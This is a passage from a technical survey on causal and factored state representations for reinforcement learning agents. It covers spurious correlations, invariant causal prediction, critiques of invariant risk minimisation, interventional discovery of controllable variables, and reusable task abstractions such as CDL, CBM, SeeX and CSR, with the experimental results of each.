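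Under the theorem, every variable can be recovered up to order and sign if no two variables affect exactly the same set of pixels and the effects of different variables don't cancel out. The sets may overlap or contain one another, so the theorem allows a camera position that affects the whole image and an arm that affects part of it. It doesn't allow the brightness and hue of a single lamp as separate variables, because both change the same pixels.

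DSReg estimates the links by fitting local linear regressions from the latent state to the image, so it needs no decoder. With encoders trained on rendered images, it matched a method that used the true variables to find the rotation. When two variables were linked to the same pixels, it recovered the pair but couldn't separate them, as the theory predicts. The benchmarks were all simulated or rendered. The theorem also needs a starting point such as Klindt and colleagues' result, which doesn't cover a lamp that is simply on or off.

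DSReg uses neither actions nor reward, so it does not label the variables it separates as controllable, reward-relevant or distracting. Once they are separated, an agent can test whether each variable responds to actions and whether it is linked to reward.

### Which assumptions can be checked?

Some of these assumptions can be tested against recorded data, though a test can usually refute an assumption more easily than confirm it.

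| Assumption | Possible check | Limit of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Actions vary given the state | predict the action from the latent state and measure what remains | a latent state that omits something makes the variation look larger |
| Groups are independent given the past | correlate the prediction errors of the groups | a deterministic factor passes whether or not it is mixed in |
| Images reveal the whole state | see whether older images improve predictions | it can miss a hidden variable that older images don't reveal either |
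| Film and arm are similarly predictable | compute the shares from the learned predictor | the figures mean little if the encoder is wrong |
| Latent variables are normal | none from the encoder's output | training forces that output to be normal |
| Variables affect different pixels | estimate the links by regression | the estimate depends on the latent state being correct up to a rotation |

Variation in the actions is the easiest condition to meet, because whoever collects the data can add random commands and record exactly how random they were. Someone working with old recordings can measure this variation but can't increase it. Designers can also include an action that does nothing, and many robots have one.

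The assumptions about how the world produces images are much harder to test. The true Jacobian is unknown outside a simulator, and the Jacobian of a learned decoder describes the learned variables, which may themselves be wrong. Training several models from different random starts provides a partial test. If two models fit equally well but put the arm in different groups, the data and the model's assumptions did not determine the answer. Even if they agree, both may be biased towards the same wrong answer.

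## How can an agent tell a cause from a spurious correlation?

An agent can recover the hidden factors correctly and still misjudge which of them matter. Suppose again that the television shows football whenever a skilled operator controls the robot, and the news whenever a beginner does. The channel then predicts reward as well as a real cause would, and more recordings of the same two operators would only show the same correlation.

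### How a distractor comes to look relevant

Training an encoder to predict reward encourages it to keep the channel. The reward tests behind ASRs and IFactor don't prevent this, because they assume that the state includes every common cause, and here it leaves out the operator's skill.

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) deliberately introduces a spurious correlation into robot policy training by pairing each task with a particular camera viewpoint. The test then changes the pairings to see whether the policy follows the command or the view. One of the compared models, labelled "entangled", never succeeded on the new pairings.

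A weaker correlation may do little harm. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) trained language-model agents with reinforcement learning to decide when to use a tool. Some prompts contained superficial cues that correlated with the need for the tool. The agents learned to rely on the cues, but this effect largely disappeared once the correlation fell below about 80 per cent. A denser reward, based on whether the tool was necessary, removed the effect without lowering performance.

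Action prediction can fail when the recorded policy reacted to the noise, as in Efroni and colleagues' two-bit example. Levine, Stone and Zhang (2025) explain in *Offline Action-Free Learning of Ex-BMDPs by Comparing Diverse Datasets* that such noise indirectly influences the agent's movements, so the learned representation may include it.

Suppose that 90 per cent of the time, an operator pushes the arm left when football is on and right when the news is on. The arm sometimes slips, so its movement matches the command only 80 per cent of the time. An encoder that stores the channel can predict the action with 90 per cent accuracy, while one that stores the arm's position reaches 80 per cent. If the encoder has room for only one, training on action prediction favours the channel.

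### Correlations that the agent creates

An agent's own behaviour can also produce a misleading correlation. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this policy confounding. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) illustrates it with a corridor whose positions are numbered 0 to 6. The agent starts at position 2, must fetch a key at the beginning of the corridor, and then earns 1 point for reaching the door at the far end. It sees its position and whether it has the key.

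An agent that follows the best policy always has the key by the time it reaches position 6, so it can ignore the key and move right from there. If a test starts the agent at position 6 without the key, it still heads for the door and earns nothing. The agent ignores a real cause of reward because its position normally indicates whether it has the key.

As the agent improves, its data contain less evidence that the key matters, because it reaches position 6 without the key less often. It has the key on 83.2 per cent of its visits there when it acts randomly, and on 99.9 per cent when it picks the best action 90 per cent of the time.

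Suau finds that using the advantage function in policy-gradient training, a common choice, reduces the problem. Policy-gradient methods make an action more or less likely according to how well it turned out. Moving right at position 6 has a value of 1 with the key and 0 without it. If these values are the weights, visits without the key contribute nothing. The advantage function subtracts the average value at that position, which is 0.695 under random actions. The weights become 0.305 and −0.695, so a rare visit without the key counts more than twice as much as a visit with it.

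In three small grid worlds, agents trained with advantages coped well when a test forced them off their usual path, while agents trained with raw values did poorly. Rescaling the advantages within each batch, as many implementations of PPO do, removed the benefit. Suau draws no conclusion about more complex environments and notes that advantages don't guarantee a causal representation.

### A regression in two rooms

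A spurious correlation may change when the environment changes. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) turns this into a statistical test. The test uses the fact that the distribution of a variable given all its direct causes stays the same in every environment, unless someone intervenes on the variable itself.

Let $x$ be how far the robot presses its button, $y$ the reward and $z$ the brightness of the television. In both rooms, $y$ equals $x$ plus noise of variance 1. In the first room, a technician turns the brightness up when the reward is high, so $z$ equals $y$ plus noise of variance 1. In the second, another technician turns it down, so $z$ equals $-y$ plus the same kind of noise. The variance of $x$ is 1 in the first room and 3 in the second. These are the best linear predictions of $y$:

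| Predictors | First room | Second room | Same relation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | variance of $y$ is 2 | variance of $y$ is 4 | no |
| $x$ | $x$ | $x$ | yes |
| $z$ | $0.67z$ | $-0.80z$ | no |
| $x$ and $z$ | $0.5x + 0.5z$ | $0.5x - 0.5z$ | no |

In the first room, adding $z$ to $x$ reduces the variance of the prediction error from 1 to 0.5, so ordinary training uses $z$. In the second room, the predictor trained on both in the first room has an error variance of 5.5, while the predictor that uses only $x$ still has a variance of 1.

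Invariant causal prediction tests every subset of the variables in this way and returns the variables that appear in every subset that passes. Here only $\{x\}$ passes, so the method returns $x$. If $x$ had the same variance in both rooms, the reward would also have the same distribution in both. The empty set would then pass, and the method would return no causes. It also returns no causes whenever there is only one environment.

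Because of this caution, at a significance level of 5 per cent the method selects a non-cause with a probability of at most 5 per cent, however few or similar the environments are. To find every cause, it also needs suitable environments. For linear models with normal noise, Peters and colleagues prove that a separate intervention on each variable except the target is enough, as is one extra environment in which the noise of all these variables changes at random. In some causal graphs, an intervention on a single cause is enough.

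### From the causes of reward to a state abstraction

Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, extend the idea to agents that must act. They consider a family of environments with the same hidden states, transitions and rewards but different observations, such as one robot in several differently painted rooms. Their analysis assumes that:

- each observation reveals the state that produced it;
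- the parts of the next observation are independent of one another, given the current observation;
- each environment results from an intervention on a single observed variable.

A note in the appendix adds that the interventions must not affect any causal ancestor of the reward.

Let $S$ contain the variables that the reward depends on directly, together with all their ancestors. According to the theorem, an agent can keep only $S$ in every environment of the family, because the result is a bisimulation. If two observations agree on $S$, they have the same expected reward. Every parent of a variable in $S$ is also in $S$, so the next values of $S$ depend only on its current values and the action. The interventions change only variables outside $S$, so this dependence is the same in every environment.

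Ancestors matter because the agent has to predict future rewards as well as the current one. In CartPole, the reward depends on the cart's position and the pole's angle, but the agent also needs their velocities to predict where the cart and pole will be next.

The theorem defines what to keep, but the agent still has to find it. When the observation is a list of variables with linear relations, Zhang and colleagues run invariant causal prediction with the reward as the target, then repeat it with each cause they find as a new target until no new causes appear. The number of subsets to test doubles with each added variable, so 20 variables give about a million subsets.

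The results of Peters and colleagues that guarantee finding all the causes involve interventions on those causes, which the theorem rules out. But those conditions are sufficient, not necessary, so an agent may still be able to find the causes without such interventions. For example, different starting positions could make $x$ vary between rooms without changing how it evolves.

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on a linear problem with three variables, the third of which was a noisy copy of the second from one step earlier. The training environments varied the noise in all three. The method dropped the copy and kept the other two variables. When new environments set the copy to unfamiliar values, a predictor built on those two had no error, while the error of an ordinary regression grew without limit.

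### The version for images

Camera images need a learned encoder. Zhang and colleagues train a shared encoder $\phi$ with a transition model that is common to all environments, and give each environment a second encoder and transition model for whatever is particular to it. A decoder combines both parts to predict the next image. The loss is

$$J = J_D + \alpha_R J_R - \alpha_C H\big(C(\phi)\big),$$

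where $J_D$ is the error in the predicted image and $J_R$ the error in the reward predicted from $\phi$. The classifier $C$ tries to tell from $\phi$ which environment an image came from. The last term rewards the encoder for keeping the classifier uncertain, which it can do by leaving the wall colour to the second encoder.

This is stricter than the regression test, which requires only that the *relation* between $x$ and the reward stays the same. The classifier penalises any difference in how often each state occurs. If the skilled operator's recordings show the arm near the button more often, the arm's position helps reveal which recording an image came from, so the loss pushes it out of $\phi$. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), which studies reward models for language models, states the necessary assumption that environments differ only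 in their spurious factors. Under that assumption, a representation with the same distribution in every environment can't depend on those factors. If it is also minimal and sufficient, it recovers the reward-relevant factors up to an invertible transformation.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method in three ways, with ten training runs each:

- They trained world models on Cheetah Run with two background colours and tested them on two others. The method had a lower error than training on one environment or on the pooled data.
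- They trained a network to imitate an expert from two camera angles and tested it from a third. Its error increased, but much more slowly than that of the alternatives.
- They trained SAC on the state variables of a cart-and-pole task, with an extra variable that was one of the true variables multiplied by 1 or 2 in training and by 3 in the test. Noise on the true variable made the extra one more attractive. The method greatly reduced the gap between training and test performance.

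The third test is the most relevant here because its distractor was designed to be a spurious feature. Plain colours are much easier to remove than a film, and only the test without images involved reinforcement learning.

### When the environments reveal too little

If the television shows football in every training environment, an agent can't learn whether the channel matters by comparing those environments. Zhang and colleagues prove this with a variable whose value never changes during training. An abstraction that keeps the variable passes every training check but can still fail in a new environment. *Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2025) gives the example of images whose blue channel is zero in every training environment, so training provides no information about blue.

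Some differences between environments can also cause problems. If one room has a slippery floor, the robot's movements follow different rules there. Zhang and colleagues note that invariant causal prediction still finds the right variables in this case, but no single set of transition rules fits every environment. A room with a different reward rule causes a worse problem, because even the true causes then fail the invariance test.

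Learned features add another difficulty because an encoder can combine unstable variables into a feature that only appears stable. Suppose a lamp and a screen both respond to whether an episode succeeds. After a success, their average readings are 1 and 3 in the first room and 3 and 1 in the second. After a failure, the averages have the opposite signs, and the noise is the same everywhere. Neither reading has a stable relation to success, so a test that selects among the original variables would reject both. But an encoder can add them together, and their sum averages 4 after a success in both rooms. In a third room where both readings average −2 after a success, the sum predicts failure.

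Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, show how general this problem is. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019, looks for features on which the same predictor is optimal in every environment. In practice, it minimises

$$\sum_e \Big[R^e(w, \phi) + \lambda \big\|\nabla_w R^e(w, \phi)\big\|^2\Big],$$

where $R^e$ is the error in environment $e$ and $w$ is the predictor on top of the features $\phi$. The gradient is zero if no small change to $w$ would improve the prediction in that environment.

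"The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization" shows that, in a linear model, IRM finds the right predictor if there are more training environments than spurious features. With fewer environments, its solution relies on spurious features, and a predictor that uses only those features can have a lower training error than the right one. A video background could easily contain hundreds of such features. For the nonlinear case, the paper constructs a predictor that nearly minimises IRM's penalised loss and behaves correctly on the training data. In sufficiently different environments, this predictor gives the same output as an ordinarily trained one on almost every input, and its accuracy is close to zero where the spurious correlations are reversed.

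Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) report in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the practical form of IRM can miss invariances even in very simple problems and then generalise worse than ordinary training. It is also very sensitive to which samples it receives. Zhang and colleagues had found IRM sensitive to tuning in their own comparison.

These results cast doubt on a common method in reinforcement learning. The survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes methods that apply the invariance penalty to a value network's prediction errors, and says that this steers the encoder towards the causal ancestors of the next state and reward. But nothing in Rosenfeld and colleagues' analysis suggests that the penalty alone achieves this when there are only a few environments.

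Part of the trouble lies in the objective and its optimisation, and *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) proposes a repaired version called MRI. These are the prediction errors on one test with coloured digits, where the colour misleads:

| Method | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| IRM, penalty method | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| IRM, second optimisation method | 0.17 | 0.47 |
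| MRI, second optimisation method | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Ideal reference | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Changing only how IRM was optimised removed almost half of its excess test error, and the new objective removed most of the rest. But a better objective can't supply missing environments, and success on a small test may not carry over. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) notes that a standardised comparison of 14 such algorithms on seven image datasets traced most earlier gains to inconsistent evaluation.

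### Intervening on the actions

An agent needn't wait for a helpful change of environment, because it can vary its own actions. Liu, Cheng and Bogdan use this to find the agent's sphere of influence, the set of observed quantities that its actions affect after any delay. Their method, Interventional Boundary Discovery (IBD), works as follows:

1. It records 80 runs of 200 steps with a simple probe policy, which moves in waves and reacts weakly to the state.
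2. It records another 80 runs in which every action is uniformly random.
3. For each observed quantity, it measures the average size of the change over 1, 5 and 10 steps in every run.
4. It tests whether these averages differ between the two sets of runs, and keeps the quantities for which they do.

A film changes by the same amount whether the robot receives waves or random commands, but the robot's joints move differently. The longer intervals catch delayed effects. Because IBD tests three intervals, it multiplies the smallest p-value by 3, so p-values of 0.004, 0.03 and 0.2 give 0.012. A further correction limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5 per cent. The test takes 32,000 steps in total, and an agent then trains on the selected quantities.

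The experiments add up to 100 distractors to the state variables of Control Suite tasks. Independent distractors drift or oscillate on their own. Mimicking distractors match the scale, variance and rhythm of real joint readings. Reward-correlated distractors rise during an episode, as the reward typically does, but depend only on time. The easy setting has 6 independent distractors, while the settings with 50 and 100 include all three kinds, mostly mimicking ones.

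The table shows mean returns and standard deviations over five runs with SAC. Conditional selection keeps the quantities that the last action helps to predict once the current state is known.

| Task and number of distractors | All quantities | Conditional selection | IBD | True state only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Walk, 6 | 857 ± 139 | 884 ± 70 | 854 ± 127 | 785 ± 128 |
| Walker Walk, 100 | 414 ± 144 | 81 ± 23 | 842 ± 121 | 785 ± 128 |
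| Cheetah Run, 50 | 113 ± 34 | 70 ± 37 | 479 ± 95 | 472 ± 35 |
| Reacher Hard, 50 | 12 ± 7 | 7 ± 6 | 929 ± 76 | 925 ± 75 |
| Finger Spin, 50 | 365 ± 13 | 4 ± 6 | 587 ± 178 | 775 ± 181 |

The walker needed no selection with six distractors. With more distractors, IBD performed nearly as well as an agent that saw only the true state, except on Finger Spin. Conditional selection did worse than no selection, even though Liu, Cheng and Bogdan gave it the number of quantities to keep. They also tried a multi-step inverse model. On Reacher, two of the six quantities it selected were distractors, and the return was 28. This version scored one quantity at a time over a fixed gap of three steps, so its failure is only weak evidence about AC-State, which learns an encoder.

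A separate experiment added a hidden process that influenced both the probe policy's actions and 12 distractors, as in the example of the operator who reacts to the television. The F1 score combines the share of selected quantities that are correct with the share of correct quantities that are selected, and equals 1 for a perfect selection. When the hidden process affected both actions and distractors, the inverse model's score fell from 0.87 to 0.73. The score for selecting quantities by their plain correlation with the action (measured as mutual information) fell from 0.92 to 0.40. IBD's score did not fall (0.93 without the hidden process and 0.95 with it), because random actions do not depend on that process.

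### What random actions leave open

IBD measures only how much a quantity changes from step to step, so it can miss an action's effect if the action shifts only the quantity's average level. When the researchers added six quantities affected in this way to each task, the standard test found between 0 and 7 per cent of them. A second test on the averages found them all. In the hidden-process experiments, 8.7 per cent of discoveries were false, instead of the intended 5 per cent. A stricter correction reduced this to zero and missed only slightly more of the true state.

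The more basic limit is that IBD tests for control and ignores reward. It would keep the music in a car and the loose blocks on a desk because the agent can change them, even if they don't affect the reward. It would drop a traffic light because the agent can't change it, and a driver who can't see the light can do no better than wait. The benchmark can't reveal this mistake, because every variable in its true state responds to the agent's actions. Even in Reacher, the state gives the ball's position relative to the arm, so it changes whenever the arm moves.

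IBD also requires the agent to act at random, which is easy in a simulator, risky on a real robot and impossible when the agent learns only from old recordings. It selects from a list of separate quantities, so an agent with a camera would first need an encoder that represents the arm and the film separately.

Random actions could still help test whether football affects the reward. The operator's skill affects the reward only through the commands, so if the commands are random, football no longer predicts a high score. An agent could check this on the same runs if random movement earns enough reward to measure. But if the room with football also has a button that is easier to press, the correlation remains whatever the agent does, and someone has to change the channel to test whether football matters.

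## Can one abstraction serve many tasks?

A new task changes what earns reward but not what the agent's actions affect. The agent can therefore learn an abstraction based on control once, before it has any task, but it has to relearn one based on reward whenever the reward changes. However, an abstraction based on control keeps information that the current task doesn't need, and it can drop information that a later task requires.

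### One robot, two tasks

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the difference with a robot, a blue block and a green block. In one task, the robot has to move the blue block to a goal area, but only when the sun is shining. In the other, it has to move the green block to another goal area in any weather. Suppose that the blocks never touch each other, and that there is also a clock on the wall. The table shows what each abstraction keeps:

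| Variable | Based on control | Based on reward, blue-block task | Based on reward, green-block task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's gripper | yes | yes | yes |
| Blue block | yes | yes | no |
| Green block | yes | no | yes |
| Sun | no | yes | no |
| Clock | no | no | no |

The abstraction based on control includes a block that the robot doesn't need in each task. It also omits the sun, so the robot can't tell when to move the blue block. The abstractions based on reward include exactly what their tasks require, but a robot that has learned only the blue-block version has to start again when someone asks it to move the green block.

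This depends on the blocks staying apart. If they could collide, each block's position would influence the other's, and both reward-based abstractions would have to keep both blocks.

### Causal Dynamics Learning

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction*, developed an abstraction based on control. Their method, CDL, sorts state variables into three groups:

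- Controllable variables are those that actions affect, either directly or through other variables.
- Action-relevant variables are beyond the agent's control but influence a controllable variable, as an obstacle does when it blocks a door.
- Action-irrelevant variables are all the others, such as the clock.

CDL drops only the action-irrelevant variables. To find out what influences what, it predicts each variable's next value with and without each possible influence, and keeps an influence if leaving it out makes the prediction clearly worse.

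CDL starts from a given list of state variables, not from images, and no variable may duplicate another. If the list contained both a robot's joint angles and the position of its hand, leaving out either one might not make predictions worse, so CDL could miss the influence of both.

The main test used a simulated robot arm at a table with a red cube that the arm could move, a green cube fixed to the table, and a blue cube that drifted at random. Three markers also drifted but touched nothing. The abstraction should drop the markers and keep all three cubes, because the green and blue ones can block the arm.

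CDL classified 90 per cent of the possible influences correctly, compared with 84 per cent for an earlier method that penalises the number of influences. However, most possible influences don't exist, so a method can score well on this measure while missing many of the real ones. About 98 per cent of the influences that CDL reported were real, but it found only 61 per cent of the real ones. It mostly missed effects of the green and blue cubes, because collisions were rare. An obstacle that the arm seldom touches during training could therefore look irrelevant.

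To test generalisation, the researchers moved the markers to unfamiliar positions and had the models predict the other variables. CDL predicted them about as well as before, although one of its three runs had wrongly learned to use a marker. Models in which every variable can depend on every other did much worse, and their accuracy fell by 60 to 90 per cent in some of the more complex tests.

The researchers then froze the dynamics model and trained only a reward predictor for each of three tasks: reaching a position, lifting the red cube, and stacking it on the green one. CDL needed the least experience for lifting and stacking, but its advantage was less clear for reaching, which is easier. Its policies also performed best in unfamiliar states. These gains require an abstraction that can leave something out, and CDL had no advantage in a grid world where any object could push or block any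 other.

### How independent is "task-independent"?

CDL supports only tasks whose reward depends only on the variables it keeps. Wang, Xiao and colleagues give the example of a reward for opening a door when the clock shows one o'clock, which their abstraction can't support. They assume that such rewards are fairly uncommon, and note that an abstraction that served every possible reward couldn't drop any variable.

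Rewards like this may be more common than CDL assumes, because instructions often work this way. Suppose a screen shows an arrow pointing left or right with equal probability, and the robot earns 1 point for putting the cube on that side. The robot can't change the arrow, and the arrow doesn't move anything, so CDL drops it. The robot then earns 0.5 points on average, whichever side it chooses, instead of the 1 point it would earn by following the arrow.

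In the table scene, CDL would fail in the same way if the task were to put the red cube on one of the markers. It can handle stacking the red cube on the green cube only because the green cube can also block the arm, which leads CDL to keep the green cube.

A fixed target doesn't cause this problem, because the agent can learn its location from the reward. For targets that vary, CDL requires someone to supply the goal as an extra input. That is easy when a designer writes the reward and has the goal's coordinates. But if an encoder has discarded the screen, the agent can't recover the arrow from its latent state.

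Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, restates the standard result that an agent can choose the best actions for any reward that depends on the hidden state if it knows the dynamics, the reward and the exact belief state. The belief state gives the probability of every possible hidden state, based on everything the agent has observed and done. Any abstraction that merges two distinguishable hidden states fails for some reward, because a task could require different actions in those states. An abstraction can therefore be task-independent only within a chosen class of tasks.

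### Sharing the dynamics instead of the abstraction

Wang, Wang and colleagues propose sharing a model of the dynamics between tasks, and deriving a separate abstraction from it for each task. Their method, causal bisimulation modelling (CBM), learns how all the variables evolve, including those that CDL would drop. For each new reward, it tests whether leaving out variable $j$ makes the reward harder to predict:

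$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ln p(r_t \mid s_t, a_t) - \ln p(r_t \mid s_t^{\neg j}, a_t)\big] \ge \epsilon.$$

Here $s_t^{\neg j}$ is the state without variable $j$, and $\epsilon$ is a small threshold. CBM keeps every variable that passes the test, along with everything that influences those variables in the shared dynamics. In the blue-block task, the block and the sun pass the test, and CBM adds the gripper based on the dynamics.

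This is the same backward selection as in an action-sufficient state representation, and the result is likewise not strictly minimal. However, the agent has to learn only the links to reward for each new task.

CBM also changes the dynamics model, which scores many candidate values for the next state instead of calculating one directly. This suits abrupt changes, such as a block starting to move when the gripper touches it. In a scene with several blocks, the change raised the share of correctly classified influences only from 87.5 to 90.5 per cent, but the share of variables correctly kept or dropped rose from 53 to 96 per cent for picking up a block and from 60 to 96 per cent for stacking. The second gain was probably larger because one false influence can bring in a variable along with everything that influences it. In this test, the method was given the true links to reward.

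They then compared complete agents on five tasks: picking, stacking, using a tool to fetch a block, and the Control Suite's cheetah and walker. They added 20 variables that were random combinations of the action's components, and 20 that were pure noise. All agents learned with SAC and used the same type of dynamics model. CBM learned at least as efficiently as CDL, Task Informed Abstractions and Denoised MDPs on every task. On picking, cheetah and walker, it came close to an agent with the ideal abstraction.

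The benefit was greatest on difficult tasks. Almost every method did well on the walker. In the tool task, an agent that used all the variables had learned only to grasp the tool after 40,000 episodes, while CBM learned much faster.

Another test in picking and stacking replaced the irrelevant variables with unfamiliar random values. CBM's performance hardly changed, but CDL's fell because its policy still used other movable blocks and the combinations of the action. This is good evidence that an abstraction can be too broad even when it contains everything the agent needs.

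The comparison with the other two methods is less informative. Task Informed Abstractions and Denoised MDPs were designed for images, so the researchers replaced their encoders with a mask over the given variables. In picking and stacking, they also allowed only the last layer of these methods' dynamics models to change. Wang, Wang and colleagues attribute the poor results to the methods' assumption that relevant and irrelevant parts evolve independently, which fails when the arm can move an irrelevant block. But the full Denoised MDP has a part, $z$, for irrelevant factors that the agent can affect, such as that block.

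Direct evidence of reuse is also limited, because only the picking and stacking tasks used dynamics that the model had learned in advance. In the other three tasks, the agent learned the dynamics from scratch along with the policy.

### Exploring before the reward is known

CDL and CBM both need a list of state variables, whereas *Leveraging Separated World Model for Exploration in Visually Distracted Environments* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) starts from images with videos in the background. An agent without a task can explore by seeking situations that its world model predicts poorly, but an unpredictable background video makes every situation seem worth exploring.

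SeeX divides the world model into an endogenous part, which receives the action, and an exogenous part, which doesn't. It does this with a mask and an extra decoder like those of Task Informed Abstractions. Before the agent has a task, it seeks situations where five predictors disagree, as in Plan2Explore, but SeeX's predictors predict only the endogenous state. If the separation works, a distracting film doesn't affect exploration.

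A bound explains why this could help with any later task. Let $\varepsilon$ be the model's average error under the exploration policy that makes this error largest. The error is the total variation distance, which ranges from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for completely different ones. For any reward function, planning in the model instead of the real world loses at most

$$\frac{4\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\varepsilon$$

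in value. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor is 39,600. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 100, so the bound is informative only when $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.0025. It supports looking for the model's errors but promises little about the performance of a real agent.

In the experiments, agents explored for up to 2 million frames without reward, then trained on each task for 100,000 frames. The tasks included four for a walker, four for a four-legged robot and four for a robot arm. On Walker Stand, SeeX reached 90 per cent of an expert's score after 100,000 frames of exploration, while seven other methods needed between 400,000 and 1 million. On Walker Walk, SeeX reached 90 per cent within 500,000 frames of exploration, and none of the other methods reached it even with 2 million.

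Removing parts of SeeX showed that the separation mattered. These scores are averages over four tasks after 500,000 frames of exploration, where 1 is the score of an expert trained without distractors:

| Version | Four-legged robot | Walker |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Without separate parts | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| Without the extra decoder | 0.36 | 0.69 |

When unfamiliar videos replaced the driving videos, SeeX's average over the walker tasks fell only from 0.82 to 0.75, while the best other method's average fell from 0.70 to 0.61.

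These results show that an agent can learn a model from images once and reuse it for several rewards. But the rewards depend only on how the robot moves or where its arm reaches, so the agent never needs the exogenous part of the state. Huang, Wan and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest giving the policy some of the exogenous state when a task depends on it. This may work because their model still has to reconstruct the whole image, so training encourages it to store a displayed arrow somewhere.

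*CF-JEPA* allows another form of reuse, in which each new goal image gives the same model a new task. However, its planner would ignore a changed arrow in the goal image, just as it would ignore a traffic light. The tests also used a separate model for each of the four environments.

### Adding variables when the world changes

An agent could also start with a small representation and extend it when necessary. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations*, do this with a world model that has masks for the causal links, as in the ASR method, and a few numbers that describe each task. Their method, CSR, handles a new task in three steps:

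1. It updates only the task-specific numbers and measures how well the model predicts the next image.
2. If the error remains above its final level on the original task, CSR adds latent variables and trains the new parts of the model.
3. It switches off variables that the current task doesn't use, but keeps them for later tasks.

The researchers tested CSR on a series of CartPole tasks. They first changed the cart's mass and gravity, then added friction that varied over time, and finally allowed new levels of force. AdaRL, an earlier method, also adapts task-specific numbers but can't add variables. The maximum score is 500:

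| Method | Original task | New mass and gravity | Friction | New forces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | 500 | 398 | 312 | 356 |
| AdaRL | 500 | 468 | 410 | 408 |
| CSR | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |

CSR needed 50,000 steps for the original task, but only 2,000, 4,000 and 10,000 for the later ones. It also had the highest average in five Atari games with changing modes and difficulty levels, though its lead in Pong was small. Searching for the right number of new variables worked better than choosing a fixed or random number, but took much more computing time.

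CSR's third step keeps any variable that influences the image, the reward or another variable, so it doesn't remove distractions such as a film playing on a television. CSR also decides whether to add variables using only errors in the predicted image. If a new reward depends on a small arrow that the model never learned to represent, the missing arrow adds little to that error, and CSR might not add a variable for it. The experiments mainly changed the dynamics, the visible objects and the available actions, so they provide little evidence about how CSR handles a new reward in an unchanged scene.

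### Evidence of reuse from 2025 and 2026

Some experiments with several tasks don't test reuse. *Causal Information Prioritization for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains one causal method on many robot tasks at once, and notes that this doesn't measure generalisation to new tasks. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which an agent should learn something useful without the task's reward, then transfer it when it becomes relevant within the same continuing experience. SeeX meets only part of this standard, because it has separate phases for exploration and tasks.

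Some recent work reuses skills instead of a whole state abstraction. Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026), in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, describe states by predictions of task-independent outcomes. They find that these descriptions alone allow "optimal but limited transfer", while skills built on them considerably speed up learning in unseen tasks. *BooST* (2026) learned robot skills from recordings with an animated person moving through the scene. Its encoder consistently assigned the same skill to the same part of a task, even when the moving distractors were new.

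The most direct recent test of a changed reward comes from Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026), in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*. They extend DreamerV3 with a few named properties $s$, such as the agent's coordinates, and predict the reward only through them:

$$p(r_t \mid z_t) = \sum_s p(r_t \mid s)\, p(s \mid z_t).$$

The latent state $z_t$ still contains other information needed for control, such as which way the agent is facing. For a new task, the designer replaces the rule $p(r_t \mid s)$, for example by naming a different goal square. The agent then trains a new policy entirely inside the model.

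The tests used four navigation worlds with four rooms each, and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Each model learned one goal and then had to reach another. When training included the true properties, the new model adapted almost immediately in all five worlds. DreamerV3 received recordings relabelled with the new rewards but still failed in every world. When the researchers also retrained its world model, that helped only in the smallest world.

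Two of DreamerV3's failures are hard to interpret because it hadn't reliably learned the original task in Sokoban or the larger grid world. But a version of the new model that was never given the true properties, and also relied on relabelled recordings, adapted in four of the five worlds. This suggests that the reward predictor's structure helps by itself.

Tamassia and colleagues point out that the designer can specify rewards only in terms of the chosen properties. If those properties don't include the arrow on the screen, the designer can't refer to it in the new reward, even if the latent state encodes it.

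## Does factoring beat data augmentation, pretrained encoders and larger models?

To make an agent ignore a video playing in the background, a designer can sort the latent state into groups, randomly distort the training images, start from an encoder pretrained on millions of images, or use a larger model. The evidence so far doesn't show that factoring works better than the alternatives. In one comparison, the factored methods of 2021 and 2022 scored far below newer models without groups. In the most direct recent test, adding the four groups to a large pretrained model produced an average gain that could easily be due to chance.

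### What a fair test needs

If a factored model scores 600 and an ordinary one 400, the factoring may be responsible, but the factored model may also have had more experience, more parameters or more careful tuning. IFactor's latent state, for example, was 50% larger than the Denoised MDP's in most comparisons between the two. "Equal data" is also ambiguous, because it can mean equal training updates or equal interactions with the environment. In one experiment below, two models received about the same number of updates, but one had twice as many interactions.

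The test should also use distractors that the agent hasn't seen in training. If training and testing use the same videos, a large model can do well by memorising them.

Finally, the test needs a control that differs only in the factoring, ideally with the same networks, losses and training time but no rule about what each part of the latent state may contain. Most comparisons between published methods change many things at once. The SeeX experiments came fairly close to this ideal, and the separation clearly helped exploration in them.

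### VIBES, a world model without groups

VIBES, which Freed and colleagues presented in November 2026, has a single latent state and no image decoder. Its encoder compresses the history of images and actions into 50 numbers, $s_t$. Training maximises

$$\sum_t \left[\ln \frac{p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})}{q(s_t \mid \text{history})} + \ln p(r_t \mid s_t, a_t)\right].$$

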